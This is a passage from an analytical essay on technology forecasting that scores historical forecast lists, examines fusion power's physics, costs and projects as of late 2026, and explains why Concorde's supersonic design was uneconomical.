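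Accuracy also differed greatly between fields. Albright divided the forecasts into nine fields, and about 80% of those in computers and communication were right. In every other field, from materials and aerospace to health, 50% or less were right. Albright attributes the difference to computing's sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters in 1967 could already see and extend. Lower costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. Kahn and Wiener's list suggests that a forecaster who extended Kurzweil's pattern beyond computing would have been wrong at least half the time.

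### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest series of forecasts, with a survey roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. According to Yokoo, the first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, published in 1992, covered 1,149. Over a thousand experts replied each time. Panels later judged whether each topic had been fully realised, partially realised or not realised. Across the first five surveys combined, they judged around 70% of topics to be at least partially realised.

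Selection on the outcome can occur even here. NISTEP, the science policy institute that has run the surveys since the fifth, first scored the 1971 list about twenty years later. It assessed 530 of the 644 topics and found that 64% had at least partially arrived. Those 530 were the topics that the experts had expected to arrive before 1991, plus topics expected later that had already arrived. It left out the 114 topics expected later that had not arrived. Counting these as unrealised lowers the share to about 53%.

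The share also depends heavily on partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the results for each survey about twenty years after it took place:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
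| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The lists of topics got harder over time, so the fall from 28% to 10% does not by itself show that progress slowed or that the experts got worse. Experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realised within a short time, compared with under 2% of those in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as engineering. Panels often marked these topics as partially realised.

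A topic can count as partially realised when very little of it has happened. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years early, and the panels marked all of them as only partially realised. They include an anti-ageing therapy based on knowing how individuals age, and human efforts that would help balance the Earth's heat budget. It is hard to identify any part of the heat-budget topic that had happened by 2009. Even full realisation doesn't always mean practical use, since about a third of the fifth survey's topics asked only for scientific understanding or a developed technology.

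The surveys are most useful for showing what happens after a forecast misses its date. Over time, more of the partial successes became full ones, but the unrealised 30% did not shrink. Yokoo concludes that these topics either can't arrive within a few decades or no longer serve a purpose. In 1977, for example, experts expected that a treatment to prevent cancer from spreading through the body would arrive in 1993. The date moved back in each later survey, staying roughly fifteen to twenty years away for more than thirty years. In the ninth survey, around 2010, experts expected the technique by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032.

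The panels also recorded why topics failed, and their reasons roughly match the outcome codes. A technical problem means "not yet working", a cost problem usually means "works but does not pay", and a social problem is often "held back by choice". Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and in medicine they accounted for more than 75% of failures. Cost was more prominent in energy, transport and space. In communications and electronics, topics often failed because an alternative arrived. For example, the experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004, but another technology got there first. Such cases count as failures in the score, even though people got what they wanted.

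The newest assessment is the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). It covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again finds that about 70% have at least partially arrived. This figure slightly understates the experts' accuracy, because 147 of the topics came from the fifth survey and were included only because an earlier panel had already marked them as unrealised.

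### Military forecasts and a timing test

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average of 0.76. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, among them a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Kott and Perconti's 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, gives the same figure, "or better".

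A weapon counted, even if it wasn't in wide use, when at least one technologically developed country had a tested system, a firm offered one for sale, or an army was using one experimentally. This rule was chosen because armies often buy new weapons only when a war requires them. It is sensible for the study's purpose, but it comes closer to measuring whether a weapon had been demonstrated than whether it was practical.

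The score also measures whether forecasts were right, which isn't quite the same as whether technologies arrived. A correct forecast that a weapon would not appear raises the score as much as a correct forecast that it would. The 81 forecasts included one that aircraft would carry lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, and another that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms at all. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

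The gap between fields appears here too. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and Albright found a similar one. In the Japanese surveys, information technology also had a high share of full successes, while energy and transport had low rates overall. These three lists come from different countries and decades, so the pattern is probably real.

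*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied a much tougher test. The study, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts that Mullins could check, 47 (37%) succeeded. The success rate was almost the same for Kahn and Wiener's book, at 12 of 32, but lower for a 1964 RAND Corporation study, at only 10 or 11 of 61.

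Under this rule, a forecast fails if the technology arrives early. In an example Open Philanthropy gives, Mullins marked a 1975 forecast about which antennas NASA would have in 1985 as wrong because NASA already had them in 1972. Other forecasts weren't about arrival, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Across all subjects, 152 of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check were successes, or 35%. Another 326 remained unchecked. The success rate would be 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, and the unchecked forecasts are another reason to be careful.

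### What rates the lists support

| List | Forecasts scored | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, scored by Albright | 100 | Average of eight judges at "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Japan, first to fifth surveys | 530 or more per survey | Fully realised after about 20 years | 10–28% |
| The same surveys | As above | At least partially realised | 64–84% |
| Japan, fifth to seventh surveys | 1,596 | At least partially realised | About 70% |
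| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Partial credit for accuracy, with a tested system enough | 0.76 on average |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | Within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |

Estimates of how often forecast technologies arrived differ mostly because they define success differently. If a technology has to arrive in full, or most of a panel has to agree that it arrived, the rate within twenty to thirty-odd years is 10% to 45%. If partial arrival or one working system is enough, the rate is roughly 65% to 85%. The lower range is the relevant one for workaround arguments about practical technologies, but people who make these arguments often have the looser definition in mind.

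None of this covers centuries, for which there are only illustrations. The chemist Robert Boyle wrote a wish list in the 1660s that included flight, longer life and the transmutation of metals. *Welcome to the Future* reproduces a similar list of long-expected inventions from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It includes cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships and telephones, as well as immortality, invisibility, teleportation and telepathy. Around half of the items exist in some form, but many already existed when Clarke chose them, so that share is of very little use as a base rate. The list does show that people can want a technology for several centuries and either get it or not.

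One objection to all these rates is that forecasters list only what they already think likely, so a technology with a known obstacle should do worse than the rates suggest. The objection has some merit. Open Philanthropy notes that forecasters can be right often by making only easy forecasts, and that hardly any study has a baseline, such as a poll from the time, to show how hard the forecasts were. In Japan, the topics that experts expected soon did better than those they expected late, and the survey with the fewest short-term topics had the lowest share of full successes.

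Still, Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely, and more than half of them failed. Being listed as likely was therefore weaker evidence that a technology would arrive than it sounds. The Japanese surveys weren't limited to likely technologies. Yokoo says they sometimes included incompatible technologies, which lowers the score because rival ways of doing the same job can't all succeed.

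Forecasters also leave out technologies that do arrive. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their study, because they counted only forecasts that somebody had made. The Japanese experts came close to such an omission with cloning. They did list the cloning of livestock from body cells, but just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they predicted it would become possible in 2015. Omissions don't change the share of listed technologies that arrived, but they matter to anyone counting routes, because the route that eventually works may be one that no expert listed.

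A reasonable starting estimate is that a technology experts take seriously has about a one in three chance of becoming practical within the next few decades. The estimate should be higher for computing and lower for energy or transport, for technologies with a known obstacle, and for those that have already disappointed people for twenty years. A strong incentive should probably raise it somewhat, since Yokoo reports that topics experts had rated less important were generally less likely to arrive.

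## Fusion power

Governments have funded fusion research since the 1950s, and private investors now put billions of dollars a year into it, but no fusion plant has ever supplied electricity to a grid. The goal is cheap, clean power, and the technology is a plant that generates power by joining light nuclei. The routes are different ways of keeping the fuel hot and dense for long enough to react. Fusion was among the first examples people gave in reply to Linch, and it easily meets the test of a strong incentive.

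### What a plant must do

Nearly all designs burn deuterium and tritium. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. A neutron carries four-fifths of it out of the fuel, and a helium nucleus carries the rest, which can heat the remaining fuel. Because nuclei repel each other, the fuel has to be hotter than about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

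In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the plasma has to be. Let n be the density of fuel nuclei and T the temperature, which physicists give in thousands of electronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Let τ be the confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. The helium nuclei heat each unit of volume at a rate of n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. If we ignore the energy it radiates, it can keep itself hot when

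nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩E)

Between about 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly with the square of the temperature. Multiplying both sides by T therefore makes the right side nearly constant, at about 3 × 10^21 keV·s/m³. The left side becomes nTτ, the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. A magnetic machine with 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV would need to hold its heat for about two seconds. A laser experiment holds its heat for around a ten-billionth of a second, so its fuel must be far denser.

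Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a high triple product (density × temperature × confinement time) can mislead if the temperature is wrong, because temperature can't be traded off against the other two quantities.

A plasma that keeps itself hot has ignited. A plant can operate with a lower triple product than ignition requires if it heats the plasma from outside. Scientific gain, or Q, is the fusion energy divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu's equations imply that, again ignoring radiation, the triple product needed for a given Q is proportional to 1/(1/5 + 1/Q). A gain of 1 requires a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition, and a gain of 10 requires two-thirds.

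Engineering gain is stricter because it compares the electricity a plant makes with the electricity it uses, so it includes the losses in the heating system and the turbines. A plant with an engineering gain well above 1 still has to sell its electricity at a competitive price to be practical. The fuel costs little, so the price depends mostly on what the plant cost to build and how often it runs. If investors need 8% of the construction cost back each year, every $1,000 of construction cost per kilowatt adds about $10 to the price of a megawatt-hour when the plant runs 90% of the time, and about $18 when repairs keep it shut half the time.

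### One shot at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to make X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). This scientific gain of 1.5 was the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment.

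NIF drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the laser, according to a speaker at the announcement (transcript from Rev, 2022). The fusion energy was about 1% of that. A plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would have recovered 1.3 megajoules, or 1/240 of the energy it drew.

The record shot, on 7 April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). If the laser again drew about 300 megajoules, the fusion energy was nearly 3% of what it drew, and could have generated about one kilowatt-hour of electricity.

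This comparison is somewhat unfair to laser fusion, because nobody designed NIF's laser to be efficient. A plant whose laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, and which again turned 40% of its heat into electricity, would break even at a gain of 25. To sell three-quarters of its electricity, the plant would need a gain of 100. With a two-megajoule laser, each shot would then leave about 17 kilowatt-hours to sell, worth perhaps a dollar at wholesale prices. Each precisely made capsule would have to cost much less than that, and a large plant would use several every second.

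NIF is a long way from such a routine. Debris has damaged its optics, and *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), a February presentation, reported that staff had temporarily capped the laser at 1.9 megajoules while they refurbished the 32 worst beamlines. An upgrade due to start operating in 2032 would raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules and the yield to more than 30 megajoules, a gain of nearly 12. The US nuclear weapons agency announced the upgrade's approval in April and gave the weapons stockpile as the reason (NNSA, 2026).

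Still, NIF's history is some of the best evidence for optimism about fusion. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, a shot in November 2013 used 1.9 megajoules of laser energy and released 0.017 megajoules of fusion energy. The 2025 record shot used about 10% more laser energy and released 500 times as much fusion energy. Most of that improvement came from learning how to make and drive the capsules, which the team could change from one shot to the next.

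### The triple product since 1957

Magnetic fusion also improved quickly at first. Wurzel and Hsu put the triple product of ZETA, a British machine of 1957, at 9 × 10^14 keV·s/m³. The Soviet T-3, a tokamak, reached 2 × 10^16 in 1969. A tokamak holds plasma in a ring using magnets and a large current through the plasma. The American tokamak Alcator C reached 1.2 × 10^20 in 1984, and another, TFTR, reached 7.9 × 10^20 in 1995. Between T-3 and TFTR, the record doubled about every 1.7 years.

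Growth then stopped, and no tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure in the three decades since. *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021) describes growth after the 1990s as less steady, with a recent jump at NIF. The next big step by a government programme in Wurzel and Hsu's table is ITER, an international tokamak in southern France. It is projected to reach 7.4 × 10^21 in 2039, a little over nine times TFTR's record. Someone extending the trend in 1995 would have expected that figure by about 2001.

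TFTR's triple product makes its progress look somewhat greater than it was. Its record plasma was above 40 keV, hotter than is ideal, and the shot had a scientific gain of only 0.16. The European tokamak JET reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product. JET's last campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, set records for total fusion energy. Their gains were lower, but they were aimed at longer pulses and at preparing for ITER, so the drop doesn't show that tokamaks got worse.

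### ITER

Heat takes longer to leak out of a bigger plasma, so for decades the surest way to improve a tokamak was to build a larger one. ITER's vacuum vessel will be 19.4 metres across. When engineers lowered the sixth of its nine sections into place in July 2026, the lift took 30 hours and involved more than 100 people, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

ITER was supposed to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016 (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*), though World Nuclear News gives the original start date as 2018. The later dates below come from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* and from ITER (2024).

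| Plan | Start of operation | Deuterium–tritium fuel | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2016 | | €5.9 billion |
| 2010–2012 | 2019, then 2020 | | €13–15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

Between ITER's founding treaty in 2006 and its 2024 plan, the planned start date slipped by eighteen years. This overstates the delay, because ITER now plans to start with a more complete machine, and the planned date for using deuterium–tritium fuel has moved only four years since 2016. Assembly is also going better. The sixth vacuum vessel section was installed almost six months early, and Europe delivered its last section in October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The team expects to install the ninth in mid-2027.

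Nobody can give a firm total cost for ITER. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* explains that members contribute finished components, whose cost depends on local wages, materials and exchange rates. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated construction at $65 billion, according to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, while the project was still using a figure of about €20 billion. In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion. Europe pays for almost half of construction, so the total may well exceed €50 billion.

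ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. But according to World Nuclear News, it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. A power station with 40% efficiency would turn 500 megawatts of heat into 200 megawatts of electricity, less than ITER may need. ITER will have no turbines, because it is meant to test the physics and the components.

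### Six routes

Researchers have tried many other ways to hold the fuel. The table gives the best triple product for each of six families of machine in Wurzel and Hsu's data, in units of 10^18 keV·s/m³. Ignition in a magnetic machine requires about 3,000 of these units.

| Route | How it holds the fuel | Best triple product | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | A magnetic ring, with a large current through the plasma | 790 | 1995 |
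| Stellarator | A magnetic ring that outside coils twist, with little or no current | 62 | 2017 |
| Mirror | A straight tube with stronger fields at the ends | 1.3 | 2007 |
| Pinch | A current through the plasma squeezes it | 1.2 | 2022 |
| Field-reversed configuration | A compact plasma held partly by its own magnetic field | 0.23 | 2021 |
| Laser | Rapid heating crushes a capsule | 17,000 | 2017 |

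The laser figure isn't directly comparable, and a comparison of two laser shots shows why temperature matters. The 2017 shot reached only 4.5 keV and returned 3% of the laser energy. A 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product but reached 10.9 keV and returned 69%.

These routes have different weaknesses. The plasma in a tokamak can suddenly lose its current and damage the machine. Stellarators avoid most of that problem, but their coils are usually hard to make. A newer idea is to compress a magnetised plasma mechanically. The company General Fusion tried this with explosives. In its best shot, electron density rose almost two-hundredfold, but the temperature of the nuclei rose only from 600 to 629 electronvolts. Compression took 139 microseconds, while the electrons lost their heat in about 50 microseconds.

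Most of the six families of fusion machine would burn the same fuel, so they would face the same problems even if confinement were solved. Having six families is therefore a weaker argument for a workaround than it would be if confinement were the only difficulty.

Neutron damage is probably the hardest of these problems. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in the reactor wall and leave gas inside the metal, which makes it swell and turn brittle. No existing facility can expose a material to the dose of fusion neutrons it would receive over years in a power plant. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025) specifies a vanadium alloy for the inner wall of a stellarator plant because of its estimated 15-year life, but this is only a design estimate. If the wall failed early, operators would have to replace it by remote control because it would be radioactive.

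Tritium is scarce because half of it decays every 12 years. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power continuously would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's entire civilian stock of a few tens of kilograms. Each plant therefore has to breed its own, which nobody has yet done on that scale. In July 2026 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems became the first international partner in LIBRTI, a British programme on breeding tritium (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*, 2026).

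The plant also has to remove heat from a thick blanket around the plasma and from the small area where the exhaust hits the wall. ITER has changed its inner wall from beryllium to tungsten because tungsten is more relevant to future power plants. Most designs use the heat to boil water and drive a turbine, as a coal plant does, so even if the reactor cost nothing, the owner would still have to pay for the rest of the power station.

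The last shared problem is how long each attempt can take. Akasaki's group could grow another crystal if one turned out badly. A tokamak team that finds a fault in a giant magnet may wait years to try again, and each generation of large machines takes decades. Researchers at NIF learned faster partly because they could test a new capsule without building a new laser.

Other fuels and designs would avoid some of these problems, at a price.

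| Alternative | What it avoids or reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deuterium alone | The need to breed tritium | A triple product tens of times higher, and still many neutrons |
| Deuterium and helium-3 | Most neutrons, and perhaps the steam turbine | Hotter fuel, scarce helium-3, and some neutrons from side reactions |
| Protons and boron-11 | Tritium and nearly all neutrons | Far hotter fuel, which radiates energy almost as fast as it releases it |
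| Liquid metal walls | Damage to a solid inner wall | Pumping a corrosive liquid next to a plasma that it can contaminate |
| Stronger magnets | The size and cost of each machine | Greater forces on the magnets, and more heat and neutrons on each square metre of wall |

None of these alternatives removes every barrier, and the fuels that make the engineering easier make the physics harder. Because the six routes share so many barriers, they are much less likely to produce a success than six independent attempts would be. But none of these barriers is a law of nature that forbids the technology, and an alloy that survives the neutrons would help almost every deuterium–tritium design.

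### Was it only a lack of money?

Fusion researchers usually answer the joke that their technology is always decades away by saying that the predicted dates depended on funding they never received. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration set out five levels of funding for magnetic fusion. It projected a demonstration plant by about 1990 at the highest level and by about 2005 at a moderate level, while the lowest level might never lead to one. Congress increased the budget for a few years and then cut it, and for most of the following decades spending was below even the lowest level.

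So it is wrong to treat 1990 as an unconditional promise that researchers missed. The defence also gets some support from the triple product, which rose fastest while governments were building new machines, including TFTR and JET, which reached the peaks of the 1990s. When funding fell, so did the number of large machines.

The defence still doesn't show that the money would have worked. The 1976 planners based their dates on the assumption that each experiment would succeed well enough to justify the next, and planners of large fusion machines have a poor record of estimating costs. Their original estimate for ITER was too low by a factor of at least three and perhaps much more. If the 1976 planners made a similar mistake, their highest budget might have bought something closer to their moderate programme.

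ITER was late despite having a lot of money. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, faulty components and a pause that the French nuclear regulator demanded. A larger budget might have paid for more testing and spare parts but would not have removed all three causes. ITER is also an imperfect test of what funding can achieve, because its seven members share the manufacturing for political reasons. A single government or company might have done better.

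The plan was also for a demonstration plant, so success in 1990 would not have settled the price of fusion power. Low budgets seem to have delayed fusion by many years, though nobody can say how many. That delay doesn't seem to show that fusion would be practical by now with more funding, and classing fusion as "held back by choice" would assume that it would be.

### Where the projects stand in late 2026

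Lack of funding is now a weaker explanation for the absence of practical fusion power. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in private funding in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. It also reports that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has the strongest case among the private firms. It is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts with high-temperature superconductors, which can carry large currents in very strong magnetic fields. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. A much smaller machine can therefore produce the same power. This is a workaround for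 the limit on field strength that made ITER so big.

At the end of August, the company's Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". The company designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short of that and still exceed 1. Reviewers had worried most about the magnets. A large prototype worked in 2021, and by August the team had tested 13 of the production magnets for the main field, with nearly identical results. SPARC will begin with low-power plasmas, so it will not reach a gain above 1 immediately. Wurzel and Hsu list its projected performance under 2027.

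Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion in funding in July, bringing its total to $4 billion. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has also applied to connect its planned power plant, ARC, to the grid in the 2030s. SPARC could resolve many questions about plasma and magnets, but far fewer about breeding tritium or how long a reactor wall lasts.

Helion, in Washington State, set the most ambitious dates and has started to retreat from them. It plans to merge and compress two field-reversed plasmas and recover electricity directly from their changing magnetic field, which would avoid the need for a steam turbine. Its preferred fuel, deuterium and helium-3, would avoid much of the neutron damage. Helion expected its prototype, Polaris, to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser,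 2026) reports that the stated aim is now only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

Helion's first commercial plant, Orion, has a contract with Microsoft and a target of 50 megawatts. The company has removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, and an executive said in the summer that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. Orion received two state licences in June, for radioactive materials and emissions, according to Łysoń (2026), in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*. Investors have continued to fund Helion, which increased its latest funding round to $500 million in September, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*.

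Two physicists published criticisms of Helion's approach this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Helion also needs the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, but Karl Lackner found that they probably wouldn't in a power plant. Helion answers that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. A measurement from Polaris could settle much of this, but Neuhauser notes that Helion shares much less of its research than its competitors do.

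China belongs to ITER and also has a large programme of its own. In January 2025 its EAST tokamak sustained a plasma for more than 1,000 seconds. Long pulses matter for a power plant, but EAST's best triple product in Wurzel and Hsu's table is only about a hundredth of TFTR's. In 2025 Chinese engineers were assembling a newer tokamak, BEST, which is meant to burn deuterium and tritium and was due to be completed in 2027. If that schedule holds, BEST will test the compact tokamak outside the private firms.

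Others are at an earlier stage. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a test site in New Mexico in August. On 2 December, the European Commission published a strategy that aims to have rules, industry and finance ready by 2034 so that companies can build commercial plants. Feore stresses that 2034 is not a date for generating electricity. Two pilot facilities due in the early 2030s will not generate electricity.

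### What would count as success

Fusion is still coded "not yet working". A gain above 1 in SPARC would be a first for magnetic fusion, but it would not change the code, because the technology is meant to supply electricity. If a plant spent several months supplying more electricity to a grid than it drew, the code would change at least to "works but does not pay". Fusion would count as practical once buyers chose more such plants without special support. The code would then be "arrived as planned" if a tokamak got there first, or "arrived by another route" if something like Helion's machine did.

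If SPARC ran at full magnetic field and still fell well short of a gain of 1, the main private workaround for ITER's size would look much weaker.

Solar panels with batteries may be meeting fusion's goal instead. In a desert, panels average about a quarter of their maximum output, so five kilowatts of panels yield about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the 24 needed to supply a steady kilowatt. A battery of around 16 kilowatt-hours can store enough of the daytime surplus to last through most nights. Factories already make both panels and batteries in huge numbers.

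Supplying a northern country with solar power is much harder in winter. Suppose a battery costs $100 for each kilowatt-hour it can hold and lasts 15 years. Storage adds about two cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour if the battery fills and empties every day, but nearly seven dollars if it does so only once a year, to save summer solar power for winter. Wind, long power lines and nuclear fission can meet some of the winter shortfall, and so could fusion if it were cheap enough.

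Solar power with batteries has therefore met much of the goal in sunny places and much less of it elsewhere. It has also made it harder for fusion to compete, because a plant that would have been competitive in 1990 might not be in 2040. Investment in fusion is nevertheless at a record high, although Simon's argument implies that a good substitute should weaken the search. One reason is the expected demand for electricity from AI data centres, which Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an investor in Pacific Fusion, mentioned at the company's groundbreaking. That demand already exists, and anything that can supply it sooner will compete with fusion for the same customers.

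## Supersonic airliners

Concorde worked, unlike any fusion plant built so far. When it began carrying passengers in 1976, it halved the flight time between London and New York, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). But it lost money on almost every route, the British and French governments never recovered what they spent on it, and no airline has flown a supersonic aircraft since 2003.

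Manufacturers in several countries worked on designs for a supersonic airliner that would cross an ocean in half the time. Governments funded this work, with gaps, from the late 1950s until 1999, so it meets the test of a strong incentive. But they were partly seeking prestige, and France in particular cared little whether the aircraft made a profit.

### Why speed costs fuel

In level flight, an aircraft's wings have to produce lift equal to its weight, and its engines have to produce thrust equal to its drag. *The Supersonic Conundrum* explains that the lift-to-drag ratio therefore determines how much thrust the aircraft needs. One tonne of thrust keeps 18 tonnes in the air at a ratio of 18, but only 7 tonnes at a ratio of 7.

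Supersonic flight lowers this ratio because it adds wave drag. Below the speed of sound, pressure changes travel ahead of the aircraft, so the air starts to move aside before the aircraft arrives. Above the speed of sound, they can't get ahead and pile up into shock waves. The aircraft has to supply the energy in those waves for as long as it flies supersonically, and this produces the extra drag. For a slender body of the best shape, wave drag rises with the square of the volume and falls with the fourth power of the length, which is why Concorde was 62 metres long but had only four seats in each row.

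Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose work in Britain helped to shape Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best ratio that a good design can reach. If M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, the ratio is about

4(M + 3) / M

This gives a maximum lift-to-drag ratio of 18 at Mach 0.85, the speed of a Boeing 747, and 10 at Mach 2. The early 747 achieved nearly 18. Concorde achieved only about 7.1 at Mach 2, partly because its wing also had to work at take-off and landing speeds.

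Concorde's engines made up for some of the loss by turning a larger share of the fuel's energy into useful work at Mach 2 than the 747's did at Mach 0.85. The fuel burned per kilometre is the drag divided by the engine efficiency and by the energy in a kilogram of fuel, about 43 megajoules. The table shows the results for typical weights in the middle of an Atlantic crossing.

| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
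|---|---|---|
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.1 | 17.7 |
| Engine efficiency | 41% | 33% |
| Weight in mid-flight | 140 tonnes | 280 tonnes |
| Fuel per kilometre | 11 kg | 11 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 370 |
| Fuel per seat for each 100 km | 11 kg | 3 kg |

The two aircraft burned about the same amount of fuel per kilometre, but the 747 carried nearly four times as many people. It also had room for cargo, so it burned only about a sixth as much fuel per tonne of payload.

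Range suffers in the same way. If W₁ is the weight at the start of the cruise and W₂ the weight at the end, the distance an aircraft can fly is proportional to

engine efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio × ln(W₁ / W₂)

If each aircraft burned 40% of its starting weight as fuel, Concorde would fly about 6,600 kilometres and the 747 about 13,100. London to New York is about 5,550 kilometres, and an airliner also needs fuel for climbing, delays and diversions. Concorde could not have made the crossing if its range had been 2% shorter. *Concorde An Engineering Failure* gives a shortage of engine thrust as the cause, and adds that flights from Washington had to carry fewer passengers.

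If Concorde had reached Küchemann's lift-to-drag ratio of 10, it could have flown the same 6,600 kilometres by burning 31% of its starting weight in fuel instead of 40%. The fuel saved would have weighed more than its entire payload, which was about 6% of its take-off weight.

According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopaedia, the British committee that studied supersonic airliners in the 1950s expected them to have about half the lift-to-drag ratio of subsonic aircraft. The committee argued that faster aircraft could make more trips, so an airline would need fewer of them, and that this would outweigh the extra fuel as long as fuel was a small part of the cost.

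A made-up example shows why this was reasonable and why it failed. Suppose a subsonic seat costs $100: $10 for fuel, $50 for things that depend on flight time, such as the aircraft and crew, and $40 for everything else. Doubling the speed cuts the $50 to $25. If the fuel bill doubles to $20, the supersonic seat costs $85. But if the aircraft needs four times the fuel, the seat costs $105. If the price of fuel then triples, the subsonic seat costs $120 and the supersonic one $185.

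Even this comparison is too favorable to Concorde, because it assumes that a supersonic seat costs no more to build than a subsonic one. Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 and had about a quarter of the seats, so each seat cost about eight times as much.

### Remedies that conflict

Engineers had a remedy for nearly every one of Concorde's faults, but most of the remedies made another fault worse.

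The engines are the clearest example. A jet engine can produce the same thrust by pushing a lot of air slowly or a little air fast. The first way is quieter, but it needs a wider engine, which causes more drag at supersonic speed. Halving the exhaust speed at take-off requires four times the exhaust area for the same thrust. It also cuts the noise by about 18 decibels under the usual law for jet noise, though that law is only approximate for exhausts as fast as Concorde's. The Concorde team spent millions on noise research and found that suppressors would increase fuel use and reduce range too much to be usable.

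To avoid a compromise between the wing shapes suited to take-off and supersonic flight, Boeing designed an American airliner with wings that swung out for the first and folded back for the second. The swinging mechanism took up space needed for fuel, and other changes added weight, so the aircraft needed larger engines or wings, which added still more. Eventually the design no longer had the range to cross the Atlantic, and Boeing gave up the swinging wing in 1968.

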